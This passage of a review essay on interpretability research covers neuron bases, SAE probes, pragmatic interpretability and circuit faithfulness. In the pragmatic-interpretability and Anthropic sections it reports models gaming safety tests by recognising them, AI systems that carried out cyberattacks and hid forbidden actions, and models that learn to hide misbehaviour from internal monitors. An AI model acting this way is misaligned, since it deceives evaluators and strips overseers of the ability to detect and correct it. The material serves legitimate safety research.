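*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) followed the essay with more systematic tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each of the model's MLP layers contains many small MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them.

The researchers first tested how many neurons the model needs at a time. For each token, they kept the 320 most strongly activated of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and ablated the other 92.2%. The prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. A loss of 2.00, for example, would rise to about 2.06, and the model would typically give the right token about 6% less probability.

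The 92.2% figure excludes each layer's shared expert, which processes every token and was left whole. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports that the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons when the shared expert is included. Ranking all the neurons together lowers this to 12% for the same rise in loss. That is still sparse, though larger dense models need more neurons per token in absolute terms.

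The same post raises a subtler problem with mixture-of-experts models. If the router sends an expert mostly similar tokens, the expert's neurons will seem selective whatever they do. In two such models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with an ordinary clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective, so much of their apparent selectivity came from the sorting. This may not apply to the model Tigges and colleagues used, because its router depends much less on what the token is, but nobody has yet run the check there.

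Tigges and colleagues looked for a way to count a neuron's jobs that relies less on human judgement. They traced which earlier parts of the model drive each strong activation and which later parts use it, then grouped activations with similar circuits into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode, or one mode that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. A neuron for Colorado, for instance, has a rare second mode for tornadoes. The researchers accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. Someone still has to decide how similar two circuits must be to count as one mode, but that decision is based on what the model does with the neuron rather than on whether two texts seem alike to a reader.

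### Do the descriptions predict anything?

If a neuron has a function that can be described, the description should predict when the neuron fires. Tigges and colleagues had AI agents experiment on each neuron and write a description of it. Another model then used the description to tell passages that activate the neuron from random text, with 95% accuracy.

Random text makes this an easy test. A random passage will rarely mention Colorado or anywhere else in the American West, so "Colorado" and "places in the American West" would score about equally well as descriptions of a neuron. Passages about Utah would tell them apart. The same accuracy would also be less useful for searching ordinary text. If a neuron fires strongly in 100 passages out of 100,000, and the judge is wrong 5% of the time in either direction, the judge would find 95 of the 100 but also flag about 5,000 passages in which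 the neuron did not fire strongly.

Two further tests are more demanding. In one, a model read the description and estimated the neuron's activation at each token in passages where the neuron fires strongly. The researchers then ablated the neuron and substituted the estimates, which undid 73% of the damage that such a substitution could undo. A description that captured only the general topic would probably not be enough for this, because the estimates have to be high and low in the right places. In the other test, a model used the descriptions to write text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. A description that only summarized the examples already seen would be unlikely to make this possible.

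Both tests concern strong activations, which limits what they can establish. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their effect in the top and bottom 3% of their range. Removing the weak activations did little harm on average, but an average over ordinary text can hide a few cases where those activations matter a great deal.

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, makes a related objection. One reason to study a model's internals is to anticipate unfamiliar and harmful behaviour, so descriptions that work on familiar text may fail where people need them most. The post asks for tests on gibberish, on patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself, on tokens known to cause strange behaviour, and on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. It also suggests a simple standard, which is whether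 an explanation predicts the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does.

### What a neuron writes

The evidence so far mostly concerns what makes a neuron fire. Shone and Dunlap at Anthropic looked instead at what a neuron contributes to the model's output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Its inputs combine computer security with the Bible, but its effect on the output is simple, because in both cases it makes the model more likely to write "John". An automatic description based on the neuron's inputs did not mention the name.

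The J-lens estimates how a vector at a given layer, such as a neuron's output vector, affects what the model goes on to produce, averaged over many positions in many texts. Read this way, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. Neurons' outputs also kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model when moved to other layers. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that neurons steer a model about as well as trained methods do.

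The 1% is a different kind of figure from Cammarata's 90%, and it doesn't resolve every form of the original complaint. The "John" neuron is easy to understand for someone who wants to know why the model wrote a name, but it is still ambiguous for someone who wants to detect discussion of hacking tools. The figure also depends on how accurate the readout is. Ayonrinde and Lindsey, who developed an improved J-lens, found that some text positions add enough noise to corrupt the average, and that the lens can surface spurious words.

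Shone and Dunlap also examined facts, which had seemed to be spread across too many neurons to trace. Researchers usually have to change many neurons before the model gets a fact wrong, but those neurons generally stand for concepts related to the fact, so a person can still interpret each one's contribution. The explanation is longer than it would be if a single neuron stood for "Austin is the capital of Texas", but it is still understandable.

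### Where superposition may remain

Readable neurons don't rule out superposition. A network could have clean neurons and still represent more concepts than it has dimensions somewhere else.

Linsefors (2026) defends a position of this kind in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*. In a well-trained model that is close to full capacity, Linsefors expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not among the MLP neurons. The stream needs compression much more because every layer's neurons write to the same few thousand dimensions. If the neurons were in superposition too, false readings like the −0.5 in the three-feature example would build up during the computation, and the work of correcting them would probably outweigh the benefit of the extra storage. Linsefors also points out that the decomposition by Bushnaq and colleagues used fewer MLP subcomponents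 than the model has MLP neurons. If those layers performed many more computations than they have neurons, the decomposition should have needed more subcomponents, although it could have missed computations that the model rarely uses.

Other results are less favourable to neurons. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compared neurons with principal components, the directions along which activations vary most, in an image classifier called AlexNet. The principal components gave more complete explanations that were also easier to interpret. This suggests that neurons are not automatically the best units for explaining a network, though the result may not apply to current language models. AlexNet dates from 2012, before the architectural improvements that Cammarata credits for the cleaner neurons in InceptionV1.

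The comparison with learned features is also unsettled. According to 高, Cammarata found that SAE features responded several times more broadly than the neurons, although SAEs are supposed to separate mixtures into narrower parts. But breadth depends on the SAE's size, because larger SAEs split features into more specific versions. Arora and colleagues recommend comparing any new kind of learned feature with MLP neurons, which recent circuit studies had mostly not done.

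If Linsefors is right, using neurons as nodes solves only part of the problem. Neurons share the same crowded stream as transcoder features, so many of the connections between them may be accidental too. A method such as RelP can pick out the connections that matter on a particular prompt, but the weights alone won't show which ones matter in general.

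## The case against making full circuit explanations the goal

Researchers who work on sparse training, learned features, weight decomposition and neuron-level analysis hope to explain a network through its parts, in a way people can follow. Some researchers think this goal is a mistake in principle. Others think it may be possible but that work towards it has produced too little so far, or that other work is now more urgent. These objections are independent, so someone could believe that full explanations are possible and still think researchers should spend the next few years on something else.

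### Whether a short explanation exists

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott object to the goal in principle. They regard neural networks as complex systems, in which huge numbers of components affect one another through weak, nonlinear connections. Scientists rarely explain such systems from the bottom up. Meteorologists don't track individual air molecules, and few psychologists try to explain behaviour by adding up every neuron's contribution. People often can't explain even their own choices. A driver who picks one of two similar parking spaces may be unable to say why, because too many small influences went into the choice. If a model's decisions are like this, there may be no short series of steps to discover.

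They also argue that any explanation a person can hold in mind will leave out some of what an advanced model does. The model's weights take up terabytes, while such an explanation takes up perhaps a kilobyte, a billion times less. They reason that if a paragraph could capture what the model does, engineers could probably have built a far smaller model to do the same job. The explanation will tend to omit unusual cases, which are often where the risks lie.

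Short explanations can still be useful. "A list of names with a phone number for each" accurately describes a phone book and helps people use it, even though they couldn't work out the numbers from that description. Circuit researchers also usually explain one behaviour at a time, which needs much less detail than explaining a whole model.

The size argument is much stronger against explanations meant to rule something out. A commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao's defence of full understanding, argues that even someone with plenty of time and only one question about a model would have to account for all of the model's detail to be certain of the answer, because hidden structure anywhere in the model could overturn it. The commenter had once hoped for explanations that fall short of proof but are much more reliable than simpler methods. That hope weakened partly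 because of self-repair, in which other parts of a model compensate when researchers ablate one part, so the ablation may not show what that part normally does.

Circuit studies give mixed evidence on unusual cases. The six-part circuit that Bushnaq and colleagues found for "The princess lost" omits most of what suppresses competing words. But the bracket-counting circuit helped Gao and colleagues find model mistakes that did not appear in their task examples. Studying a circuit can reveal exceptions that nobody knew to look for, at least when the circuit is small enough to follow.

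Hendrycks and Hiscott favour working from the top down. In representation engineering, which Hendrycks helped to develop, researchers look for patterns of activity across many neurons that correspond to a trait such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken those patterns. Hendrycks and Hiscott point out that models often behave much the same after researchers remove entire layers, which suggests to them that individual parts reveal little. But several parts may do the same job, in which case each could still be understandable.

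### A test of learned features

Whether or not full explanations are possible in principle, Hendrycks and Hiscott say that the returns from interpretability have been "roughly nonexistent". One example they give is saliency maps, which are meant to highlight the parts of an image that mattered to a model's decision. Some of these maps barely changed when researchers replaced the weights in layers of the model with random numbers. Another example is a neuron in BERT, an early language model, that seemed to respond to one kind of sentence until researchers tested it on a different set of texts. Their most recent example is a project at Google DeepMind.

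In that project, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) asked whether SAE features would help with a practical job, which was to detect when a user wants help doing harm. They used Gemma 2 9B, a chat model from Google, and compared SAEs with a much simpler tool called a linear probe. A linear probe learns one direction w and one offset b from labelled examples, and scores a vector of activations x as

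score = w · x + b

A high score means the request is probably harmful. The researchers also trained sparse SAE probes, which work the same way but use only a few SAE features as inputs.

They trained the probes on 4,046 prompts made from harmful and ordinary requests. Some harmful requests came with jailbreaks. Other prompts looked harmful but were innocent, such as a request to count the words in a harmful text. The harder test used 3,850 prompts based on other datasets, with jailbreaks and ways of making innocent prompts look harmful that were not used in training.

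The team expected sparse SAE probes to do better than linear probes on these unfamiliar prompts. A linear probe can use every dimension of the activations, so it has many chances to pick up accidental patterns in its training data. A probe restricted to a few meaningful features should have fewer chances to do so.

However, the linear probe did better, with an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar kinds of prompt and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt will score higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5, and 0.999 means the probe puts about one pair in a thousand in the wrong order. A probe using a single SAE feature could not fit the training data. A probe using about 20 features fit the data and handled new prompts of the same kind, but did clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed about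 half the gap.

The researchers also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations, which let it use all the features at once. It scored only 0.002 lower than the ordinary linear probe on familiar kinds of prompt, but 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones. The restriction to a few features therefore can't fully explain the problem. The SAE had also lost some relevant information, which was left in the error ε.

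The SAEs did help the researchers check their data. In an early version of the experiment, one of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. The researchers realised that only the harmless prompts contained questions, and they corrected this before the final comparison. Smith and colleagues point out that the correction slightly favours the linear probe, which might otherwise have relied on the same difference. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni and colleagues, 2025) found that simpler methods could also reveal such flaws. In its tests, SAE probes sometimes did best on individual datasets, but adding them to a collection of simpler probes didn't consistently improve the results. Anthropic researchers had found a slight advantage for SAEs in detecting misuse related to biology.

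These results are good evidence against relying on SAEs to detect a known problem when labelled examples are available. They bear less directly on circuits. A linear probe finds a direction that helps detect the problem, but it does not show how the model uses that direction, which may mix many concepts. "Harmful intent" might not correspond to a few simple concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would do badly on this test. Smith and colleagues consider this one of several possible causes of the SAEs' poor results. They did not test neurons or weight decompositions, whose supporters published their main results on language models a year later.

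The team put more weight on the lack of successes elsewhere than on this one experiment. It reasoned that if SAEs were a major advance, it would have been easier to find important tasks on which they beat simple methods. The team therefore made fundamental SAE research a lower priority, and it doubted that transcoders would be a major advance either. It still expected SAEs to be useful for exploring behaviour that nobody can explain.

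The broader claim that interpretability research has had almost no benefits is too strong. Stanford's *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* gives several cases in which it led to better models. In one, the discovery of induction heads, attention heads that look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it, helped researchers design better state space models, an alternative to transformers. Induction heads are part of a circuit, so circuit research was useful here. But the benefit was a more capable design, while Hendrycks and Hiscott are mainly concerned with safety, and it did not require a full explanation of any large model.

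### Pragmatic interpretability

By the end of 2025, the DeepMind team had changed its goal as well as its view of SAEs. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) write in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the team had stopped pursuing complete reverse-engineering and now aimed to help the arrival of AGI (artificial general intelligence) go well, using whatever methods work.

The team concluded from its 2024 work on SAEs that researchers can easily mistake better scores for progress. It had judged SAEs by how accurately they reconstructed a model's activations for a given number of active features, and new designs improved this score. A perfect reconstruction would be very useful, but nobody knew what reducing the error from 15% to 10% would let researchers do that they couldn't do before.

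Nanda and colleagues therefore recommend first choosing a goal that would clearly help with safety, which they call a North Star. Researchers would then choose a proxy task, which can be measured on current models and should indicate progress towards that goal. They also recommend trying the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt, reading the model's written reasoning or training a linear probe, and developing something more complicated only if these fail.

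The main example is Anthropic's safety testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour on its existing tests was 0%, but the model had become better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action in order to pass them. Lindsey's team made the model less aware that it was in a test by subtracting a steering vector, derived from a single pair of contrasting prompts, from its activations. The rate then rose to about 8%. SAEs did not beat this simple method, and the researchers needed only a very partial understanding of the model.

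Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that in this kind of work, changing a model's activations can have side effects, which is a weakness of the 8% figure. Researchers have to check that any new bad behaviour comes from the model's reduced awareness of the test and not from the intervention itself.

A proxy task need not be this practical. In one of the exercises that Nanda and colleagues cite, some researchers trained a hidden goal into a model and others tried to discover it. Nanda and colleagues also accept tests that use an explanation of the mechanism to make a prediction that could prove wrong or to design an adversarial prompt. The bracket circuit passes a test of this kind, so the pragmatic standard does not exclude circuit research, though supporters of that standard would also ask how explaining bracket errors helps make AI safe.

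Proxy tasks can mislead too. A lie detector might score perfectly on a test in which models write "I should lie now", yet miss a model that deceives people without writing anything like that. Nanda and colleagues therefore advise researchers to keep looking for ways a method could succeed at the task but fail at the real goal.

The team had also been disappointed by the progress of full reverse-engineering. SAEs and similar methods still had substantial errors that showed no sign of disappearing, and self-repair made experiments on single parts hard to interpret. Models designed to be readable remained too expensive to build at the frontier. The behaviours that matter most had also become harder to analyse, because they often arise over long chains of reasoning and repeated tool use, while most circuit methods explain the choice of a single token.

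Nanda and colleagues call ambitious work one bet among several and do not say it should stop, but they think an additional researcher would probably do more good elsewhere. Nanda was more pessimistic in an interview for 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. According to the interviewer, Robert Wiblin, Nanda thinks the most ambitious vision is probably dead and sees no path to deeply and reliably understanding what AI systems are thinking.

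### Anthropic's change of priorities

When Anthropic's interpretability team moved towards near-term safety work, it stopped prioritising full decomposition. As Lindsey explained in December 2026, the team kept its basic research on how models think and how the effects of training generalise to new situations, but it now studies models "at different levels of abstraction", so an explanation does not have to reach the smallest parts.

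Much of the team's effort now goes into two practical problems: detecting misaligned reasoning that a model does not write down, and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour after it has happened. Lindsey considers this work urgent because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey also points out that AI systems, including Claude, have carried out cyberattacks on real people and systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it did such things, and they may not be able to find out from its written reasoning.

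This argument differs from DeepMind's. Investigating misbehaviour now would be just as urgent if full decomposition were certain to succeed in ten years, so the urgency is not evidence that full decomposition will fail. It is a reason for a company already deploying such models to put its researchers on other problems first. An investigation also starts from a particular event, which narrows what the researchers have to explain. They may be able to find the cause of one cyberattack without understanding most of the model, but they would need to understand far more of it to show that it will never attempt another.

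### The defence of full understanding

Gao's main reply is that methods people don't understand may stop working without warning. Gao compares using them to fixing faulty software by changing settings until the fault goes away, without knowing which later change will undo the fix. Future AI systems will probably differ greatly from current ones, so Gao wants to know why a safety method works, because that would help researchers judge whether it will work on the next system.

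Another commenter on Gao's essay adds that if developers train a model until its internal monitor stops flagging problems, the model may learn to hide its misbehavior instead of stopping it. The commenter thinks a full understanding of the model would be harder to evade in this way and would let developers correct the cause. This is a serious problem for simple probes, but training against any fixed measurement of a model's internals, including one based on a circuit, could also reward the model for changing how it represents what is being measured.

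Gao disagrees that ambitious work has no good way to measure progress. Researchers can test a circuit by ablating everything outside it. They can also test a written explanation of a unit by replacing the unit's activations with estimates made from the explanation, as Tigges and colleagues later did with neurons in a large model. Gao accepts that current methods fall far short, since they all score zero on the strongest tests researchers can devise, so researchers use weaker tests and gradually make them stricter.

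Nanda and colleagues would still ask what a better score lets people do, because they want to judge reverse-engineering by its results on useful tasks. Gao is willing to count a more accurate and complete explanation as progress before it has a use. Another good circuit would not settle this disagreement, because it is partly about how research succeeds.

In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, published in April 2025, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei argued for greater investment in interpretability. He hoped for something like an MRI scan for AI within five to ten years, and worried that models would become very powerful before people could understand them. He also gave reasons besides preventing harm. The law sometimes requires an explanation for a decision, and AI can predict protein structures without giving scientists any insight into the biology. A probe that only labels an output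 would not provide that explanation or insight.

Hendrycks and Hiscott accept the MRI comparison but think it supports their side, because an MRI scan can show which areas of the brain are active during a task but cannot follow a thought from neuron to neuron. They have a point. The comparison also fits Anthropic's new priorities quite well, since doctors use scans to find particular problems without waiting for a complete theory of the brain.

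One defence of seeking full circuit explanations is that basic science often becomes useful only much later. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues that people can rarely predict how the most important breakthroughs will be useful. Newton could not have foreseen the uses of mechanics, nor Darwin those of evolution, especially before they had developed their theories. If they had considered only plans likely to work within ten years, they might have chosen different problems.

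These examples show that undirected research can be very valuable, but they come from the small share of such research that succeeded. Nanda and colleagues do leave room for curiosity, suggesting that researchers explore a question for a limited period, ideally about two weeks, and then look for a proxy task to check what they found. Two weeks may be enough to notice an odd behaviour, but it would be very short for developing a new theory of how networks compute.

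How long researchers can wait for results depends partly on when AGI arrives. Nanda and colleagues think it is likely enough to arrive in two to five years that they especially value work that would be useful within that time. The commenter who worries about hidden misbehaviour thinks ambitious work could still succeed in time, partly because AI may do much of the labour. AI agents already run experiments on neurons and write the descriptions, as in the study by Tigges and colleagues. Judging whether an explanation of a whole model has left out anything important will probably be harder to automate.

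## Does an extracted circuit show what the model really computes?

To be useful for any purpose, a circuit must accurately describe what the model computes. Ablation scores test this only indirectly, because a search through millions of possible circuits may find one that produces the right output through a computation the full model never performs.

### How a search can invent a behaviour

Suppose a model's output on some input is the sum of three parts:

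a + b + c = 1 + 3 − 3 = 1

If researchers look for the smallest circuit that outputs 4, they will keep a and b and remove c, because 1 + 3 = 4. But the full model outputs 1, because c prevents it from outputting 4, so removing c creates a behaviour that the model doesn't have.

Comparing the circuit's output with the full model's would expose this mistake, but it would not reveal the problem with a circuit that keeps only a. That circuit outputs 1, as the full model does, so it gets a perfect faithfulness score of 1. Removing a from the model leaves 3 − 3 = 0, so the circuit also gets a perfect completeness score of 0. Yet it omits the model's two largest parts, which cancel out on this input but might not on another.

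An adversary that can restore any removed part catches both mistakes. Restoring c changes the first circuit's output from 4 back to 1, and restoring b changes the second circuit's output from 1 to 4. Bushnaq and colleagues built this kind of test into the training of their weight decompositions.

Three parts allow eight circuits, including the empty one, and these give six different outputs. Thirty parts allow about a billion circuits, so one is likely to come close to almost any target within range. Drori's replication of the sparse-training results, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, cites earlier work in which learned masks made networks with random weights perform well on vision tasks. One commenter objected that a search through enough oddly shaped bits of metal will find one that works as a screw, but that this doesn't make real screws uninformative. The objection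 is fair, and a working circuit may well be the one that training produced. But if the search could have found a working circuit even when training hadn't produced one, the fact that a circuit works is weak evidence that the model uses it.

### Pruned circuits that misdescribe the model

Drori tested the pruning method of Gao and colleagues, which learns a mask that leaves few nodes while keeping the task loss low. The tests used four two-layer transformers trained on SimpleStories, a collection of short stories in simple English. One was dense, and in the other three, between 1 in 64 and 1 in 500 weights were nonzero.

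In the first of three tasks, the model matches "he" or "she" to a name, as in "when leo ran to the beach, he". In the second, it matches "him" or "her" to the first of two names, as in "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". In the third, it decides whether a sentence ends with a full stop or a question mark.

Gao and colleagues' main result mostly held up. On both pronoun tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model at the same loss. On the punctuation task, only two of the three sparse models did, and by a smaller margin. The circuits also looked readable.

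Drori then changed the first task so that the required word was "when" after a female name and "is" after a male one. A model trained on stories has no reason to write "when rita went to the woods, when". Pruning nevertheless found a circuit of about 30 nodes with a loss below 0.05, so it gave the required word a probability of about 95%. The real task needed only about 10 nodes for a similar loss. That difference is somewhat reassuring, but 30 nodes is still a small circuit, and someone who saw only the circuit and its loss would not know that the behaviour was invented.

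The circuit for a real task can also mislead, because it can get the right answer without a step the full model uses. In one pronoun circuit, pruning removed every query and key node, so the only attention head left spread its attention evenly over the text. In the full model, the same head finds the name by attending strongly to it from the last word. The pruned version works because the value nodes it keeps respond strongly to names and hardly at all to other words. For example, if the value is +1 at a female name, −1 at a male name and 0 elsewhere, averaging over eight tokens gives +0.125 or −0.125, which is enough to tell the names apart.

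Pruning also changed the role of some nodes, which can happen because it removes many of a node's own inputs. In a circuit for the two-name task, one node's activation at the last word was positive if the first name was female and negative if it was male. In the full model, the node's activation at that word did not depend on the first name. Another node separated questions from statements after pruning but not before. Anyone who labelled these nodes from the pruned model would have misdescribed the full model.

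The most worrying result concerns new inputs. For the two-name task, Drori pruned using only sentences in which the names had opposite genders. Two different rules give the right answer on all such sentences, but only one of them works when the genders match:

| Sentence | Match the first name | Use the opposite gender to the second name |
| --- | --- | --- |
| when leo went to the shop, mia urged … | him | him |
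| when leo went to the shop, jose urged … | him | her |

The full model was correct 89% of the time when the genders differed and 81% of the time when they matched, so it must mostly follow the first rule. Drori ran the search 100 times from different random starting points, and 77 runs produced a circuit with a loss below 0.15. Many of these circuits followed the second rule and gave the right pronoun almost no probability when the genders matched. The same search on the same data produced circuits that make opposite predictions about unfamiliar sentences.

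### Zero ablation and rescaling

Drori points out that these results are evidence against the pruning method, but little evidence on whether training sparse models is a good idea. Drori also made an important change to the method. Gao and colleagues set removed nodes to their average values (mean ablation), while Drori set them to zero (zero ablation) because this usually gave smaller circuits. In hindsight, Drori thinks mean ablation might have been more faithful, though it needed about 100 nodes for the simple pronoun task. A commenter who had run similar experiments was surprised that zero ablation gave smaller circuits, having generally found the opposite.

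Part of the problem may be layer norm, which rescales a vector to a standard size before the model uses it. Suppose the signal for "she" has a strength of 1 in a vector of length 10. Rescaling the vector to length 1 reduces the signal to 0.1. If pruning removes nine tenths of the original signal but shrinks the whole vector to length 0.2, the signal after rescaling is 0.1/0.2 = 0.5, five times as strong as it would be without pruning.

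To prevent this, Drori fixed the rescaling factors at their values in the full model. The circuits needed to reach a given loss became much larger, which suggests that the smaller ones had benefited from the effect. In one sparse model, the new circuits did better on sentences with two names of the same gender, but in another they did worse. Drori found this surprising and suspects the pruning settings may have been lucky for one model and unlucky for the other.

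The circuits that Gao and colleagues examined by hand have other support, such as the successful predictions from the bracket circuit. But the 16-fold difference in circuit size they reported depends on automatic pruning across all the tasks, and it might shrink or grow if the pruning had to find faithful circuits. Drori proposes repeating the comparison with a better pruning method, but researchers would first need a good measure of faithfulness. Drori tried measuring the share of the 20 most important nodes that each circuit includes. Every circuit scored poorly, but many of the missing nodes may only keep activations within their usual range, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean a circuit is wrong.

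Another commenter, from the team that developed parameter decomposition, had seen similar failures when pruning the team's own graphs. The commenter suspected that recent neuron circuits might have the same problem but had not checked. Drori expects attribution graphs to be more faithful because their pruning does not directly search for the nodes that give the best output. That is reasonable, but attribution graphs built from transcoders can fail in another way.

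### Transcoders that skip steps

A transcoder learns new computations to replace the model's own, so it can reach the right output in a different way. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) gives a simple example in which the original model turns each number in a list into its absolute value, handling each number separately. Olah repeated one list in the training data, with 1 in the first three places and 0 everywhere else. Because the training penalty is smaller for one active feature than for three, the transcoder learned a feature for the whole list, even though the original model has no such feature.

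The difference shows when the inputs change slightly. In the original model, changing the second number affects only the second output, but with the memorised feature it affects the first three. Penalising such differences during training largely removed the feature. Olah calls this result preliminary and adds that matching these effects exactly may be the wrong aim in a real model, where superposition blurs them.

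An ordinary transcoder has to match the model's activations after every layer, which limits how far it can depart from the model's method. Cross-layer transcoders have more freedom, since an early feature can write directly to later layers. Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, tested what they do with this freedom, in work presented at an ICML workshop. They set the weights of a small network by hand, so they knew its true circuit. The network has four inputs, each +1 or −1, and checks whether a differs from b and c also differs from d. Its first layer has four neurons and its second layer has one:

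e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

If a and b differ, either e or f is 1, and if a and b are equal, e and f are both 0. The other pair works the same way, so the sum is 2 when both pairs differ, and i is 1 only in that case.

The cross-layer transcoder reproduced the network perfectly on all 16 inputs without using any second-layer features. Eight features in the first layer worked as a lookup table. Four of them each detected one of the inputs whose answer is yes, and wrote both the intermediate results and the final answer. A circuit drawn from this transcoder would show the answer coming straight from the inputs. But in the network the answer depends on e, f, g and h, and cutting the connection between the layers destroys it. Ordinary transcoders trained on the same network kept both steps.

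Lange and colleagues trace the shortcut to the sparsity penalty. Once an early feature is active, letting it write to more layers adds little to the penalty. The usual penalty depends on the length of the vector formed by concatenating all the feature's output vectors. For one feature with four output vectors of length 1, that length is √4 = 2, whereas for four separate features with one such vector each, the lengths add up to 4.

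Real language models show signs of the same effect. In GPT-2 small, a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while ordinary transcoders had similar numbers in every layer. In Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, nearly all the contributions to the top prediction came from the first two layers of the cross-layer transcoder.

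The two kinds of transcoder also led to different explanations of how Gemma completes a well-known software licence, which grants the right to "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell" copies. The cross-layer graph suggested that the model had memorised the text. The ordinary transcoders showed general features for present-tense verbs acting together with features for words about selling. When the researchers suppressed the verb features, the model wrote "selling" instead of "sell", and they saw a similar change in a licence they had made up. They found no counterpart to these features in the cross-layer graph.

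The made-up licence is good evidence that the verb features do something general and that the cross-layer graph therefore leaves something out. It doesn't show how much the model relies on those features when it recites the real licence. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows the true circuit in Gemma and that the cross-layer version could be right in this case. A lookup table is also much easier to build for 16 inputs than for ordinary text.

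They suggest penalizing a feature separately for each layer it writes to. A commenter had briefly tried this with Qwen 3 and found that it barely changed how active features were spread across the layers.

Drori, commenting on the toy network, asked for inputs on which the transcoder and the network give different outputs, because Drori cares about an unfaithful circuit only if it leads to wrong predictions. Lange replied that two models could multiply any pair of numbers correctly by different methods, and a circuit showing one model's method would be wrong about the other model. Drori's standard is enough for forecasting behaviour, but Lange's matters more for someone who wants to know whether a model reasons through intermediate steps or has memorised the answer, even if its answers so far would be the same either way.

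### Several circuits for one behaviour

Even when a circuit matches the model perfectly, other circuits may match it equally well. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks so small that they could test every possible circuit. One network computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true, using two hidden layers of three neurons each. They found 85 circuits in it that each gave the right answer every time on their own. On average, they found 536 consistent ways to interpret a circuit's neurons as logic gates.

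XOR can be computed in several ways, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and looking for neurons that behaved like their intermediate steps. For both algorithms, changing those neurons changed the output exactly as the algorithm predicted. There were 159 ways of matching the two algorithms to the network.

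The problem was worse in larger networks. The median number of circuit readings per network rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Networks trained to compute several functions at once had fewer readings, presumably because they had less spare capacity. Choosing the smallest circuit still left more than one explanation.

These numbers probably overstate the difficulty, because a circuit only had to give the right answers with everything else removed. Some of the 85 would presumably fail if an adversary could restore the missing parts. Having rival explanations may also be harmless. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe different underlying quantities and make the same predictions. Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers could likewise accept any explanation that lets them predict and control behaviour well enough for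 their purpose.

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) looked for the same problem in five Pythia language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights. The models had to continue a repeated sequence, so after "A B C D … A B C" the right answer was D. The researchers used rare words in some prompts and common words in others, and repeated each search three times, producing 75 circuits. The circuits for rare and common words had different edges, so a researcher might have concluded that the models use different mechanisms for the two kinds of words.

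But the edges found with one kind of word also helped with the others. In every model except the smallest, the edges that most of the circuits shared recovered at least 99% of the performance. Swapping internal activations between rare and common words also did little harm. The search had apparently chosen arbitrarily among edges that could do the same job. To check that their tests could detect separate mechanisms, Makou and colleagues trained small models to use a different mechanism for each of two versions of a task, and the tests detected the difference.

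This suggests repeating the search and keeping only the edges that appear in most runs, but that only works if the circuits compute the same thing. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices in the analysis and found that the resulting circuits were not interchangeable. Similarly, some of Drori's 77 circuits followed one pronoun rule and some the other, so averaging them would hide the disagreement.

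The way researchers score circuits can also hide differences between them. If a search selects only one of a node's 100 outgoing edges, a common evaluation method still keeps all 100, because it works with whole nodes. Makou and colleagues found that this raised a circuit's accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected edges. Similarly, *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* reports that, when tested more precisely, the circuit Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small was much less faithful than they had reported.

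### Self-repair

Ablation can also mislead researchers about a correct circuit, because other parts of the network may compensate for the ablated ones, an effect called self-repair. In GPT-2 small, for example, some attention heads copy the right name to the output. When Wang and colleagues ablated those heads, "backup" heads that normally contribute little took over much of the copying.

Suppose part A contributes 3 to an answer, and part B contributes nothing while A works but contributes 2 when A is missing. Ablating A lowers the total from 3 to 2, so A appears to contribute only 1, although it normally supplies the whole answer. A search that removes the parts with the smallest effects might discard A. A circuit that contains only A has perfect faithfulness, but its completeness score is 2/3, which is poor.

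Whether B belongs in the circuit depends on what the circuit is for. B doesn't help explain how the model normally reaches its answer, so it can reasonably be left out of a description of ordinary behaviour. But anyone who plans to stop the behaviour by removing A needs to know about B.

### Stricter tests

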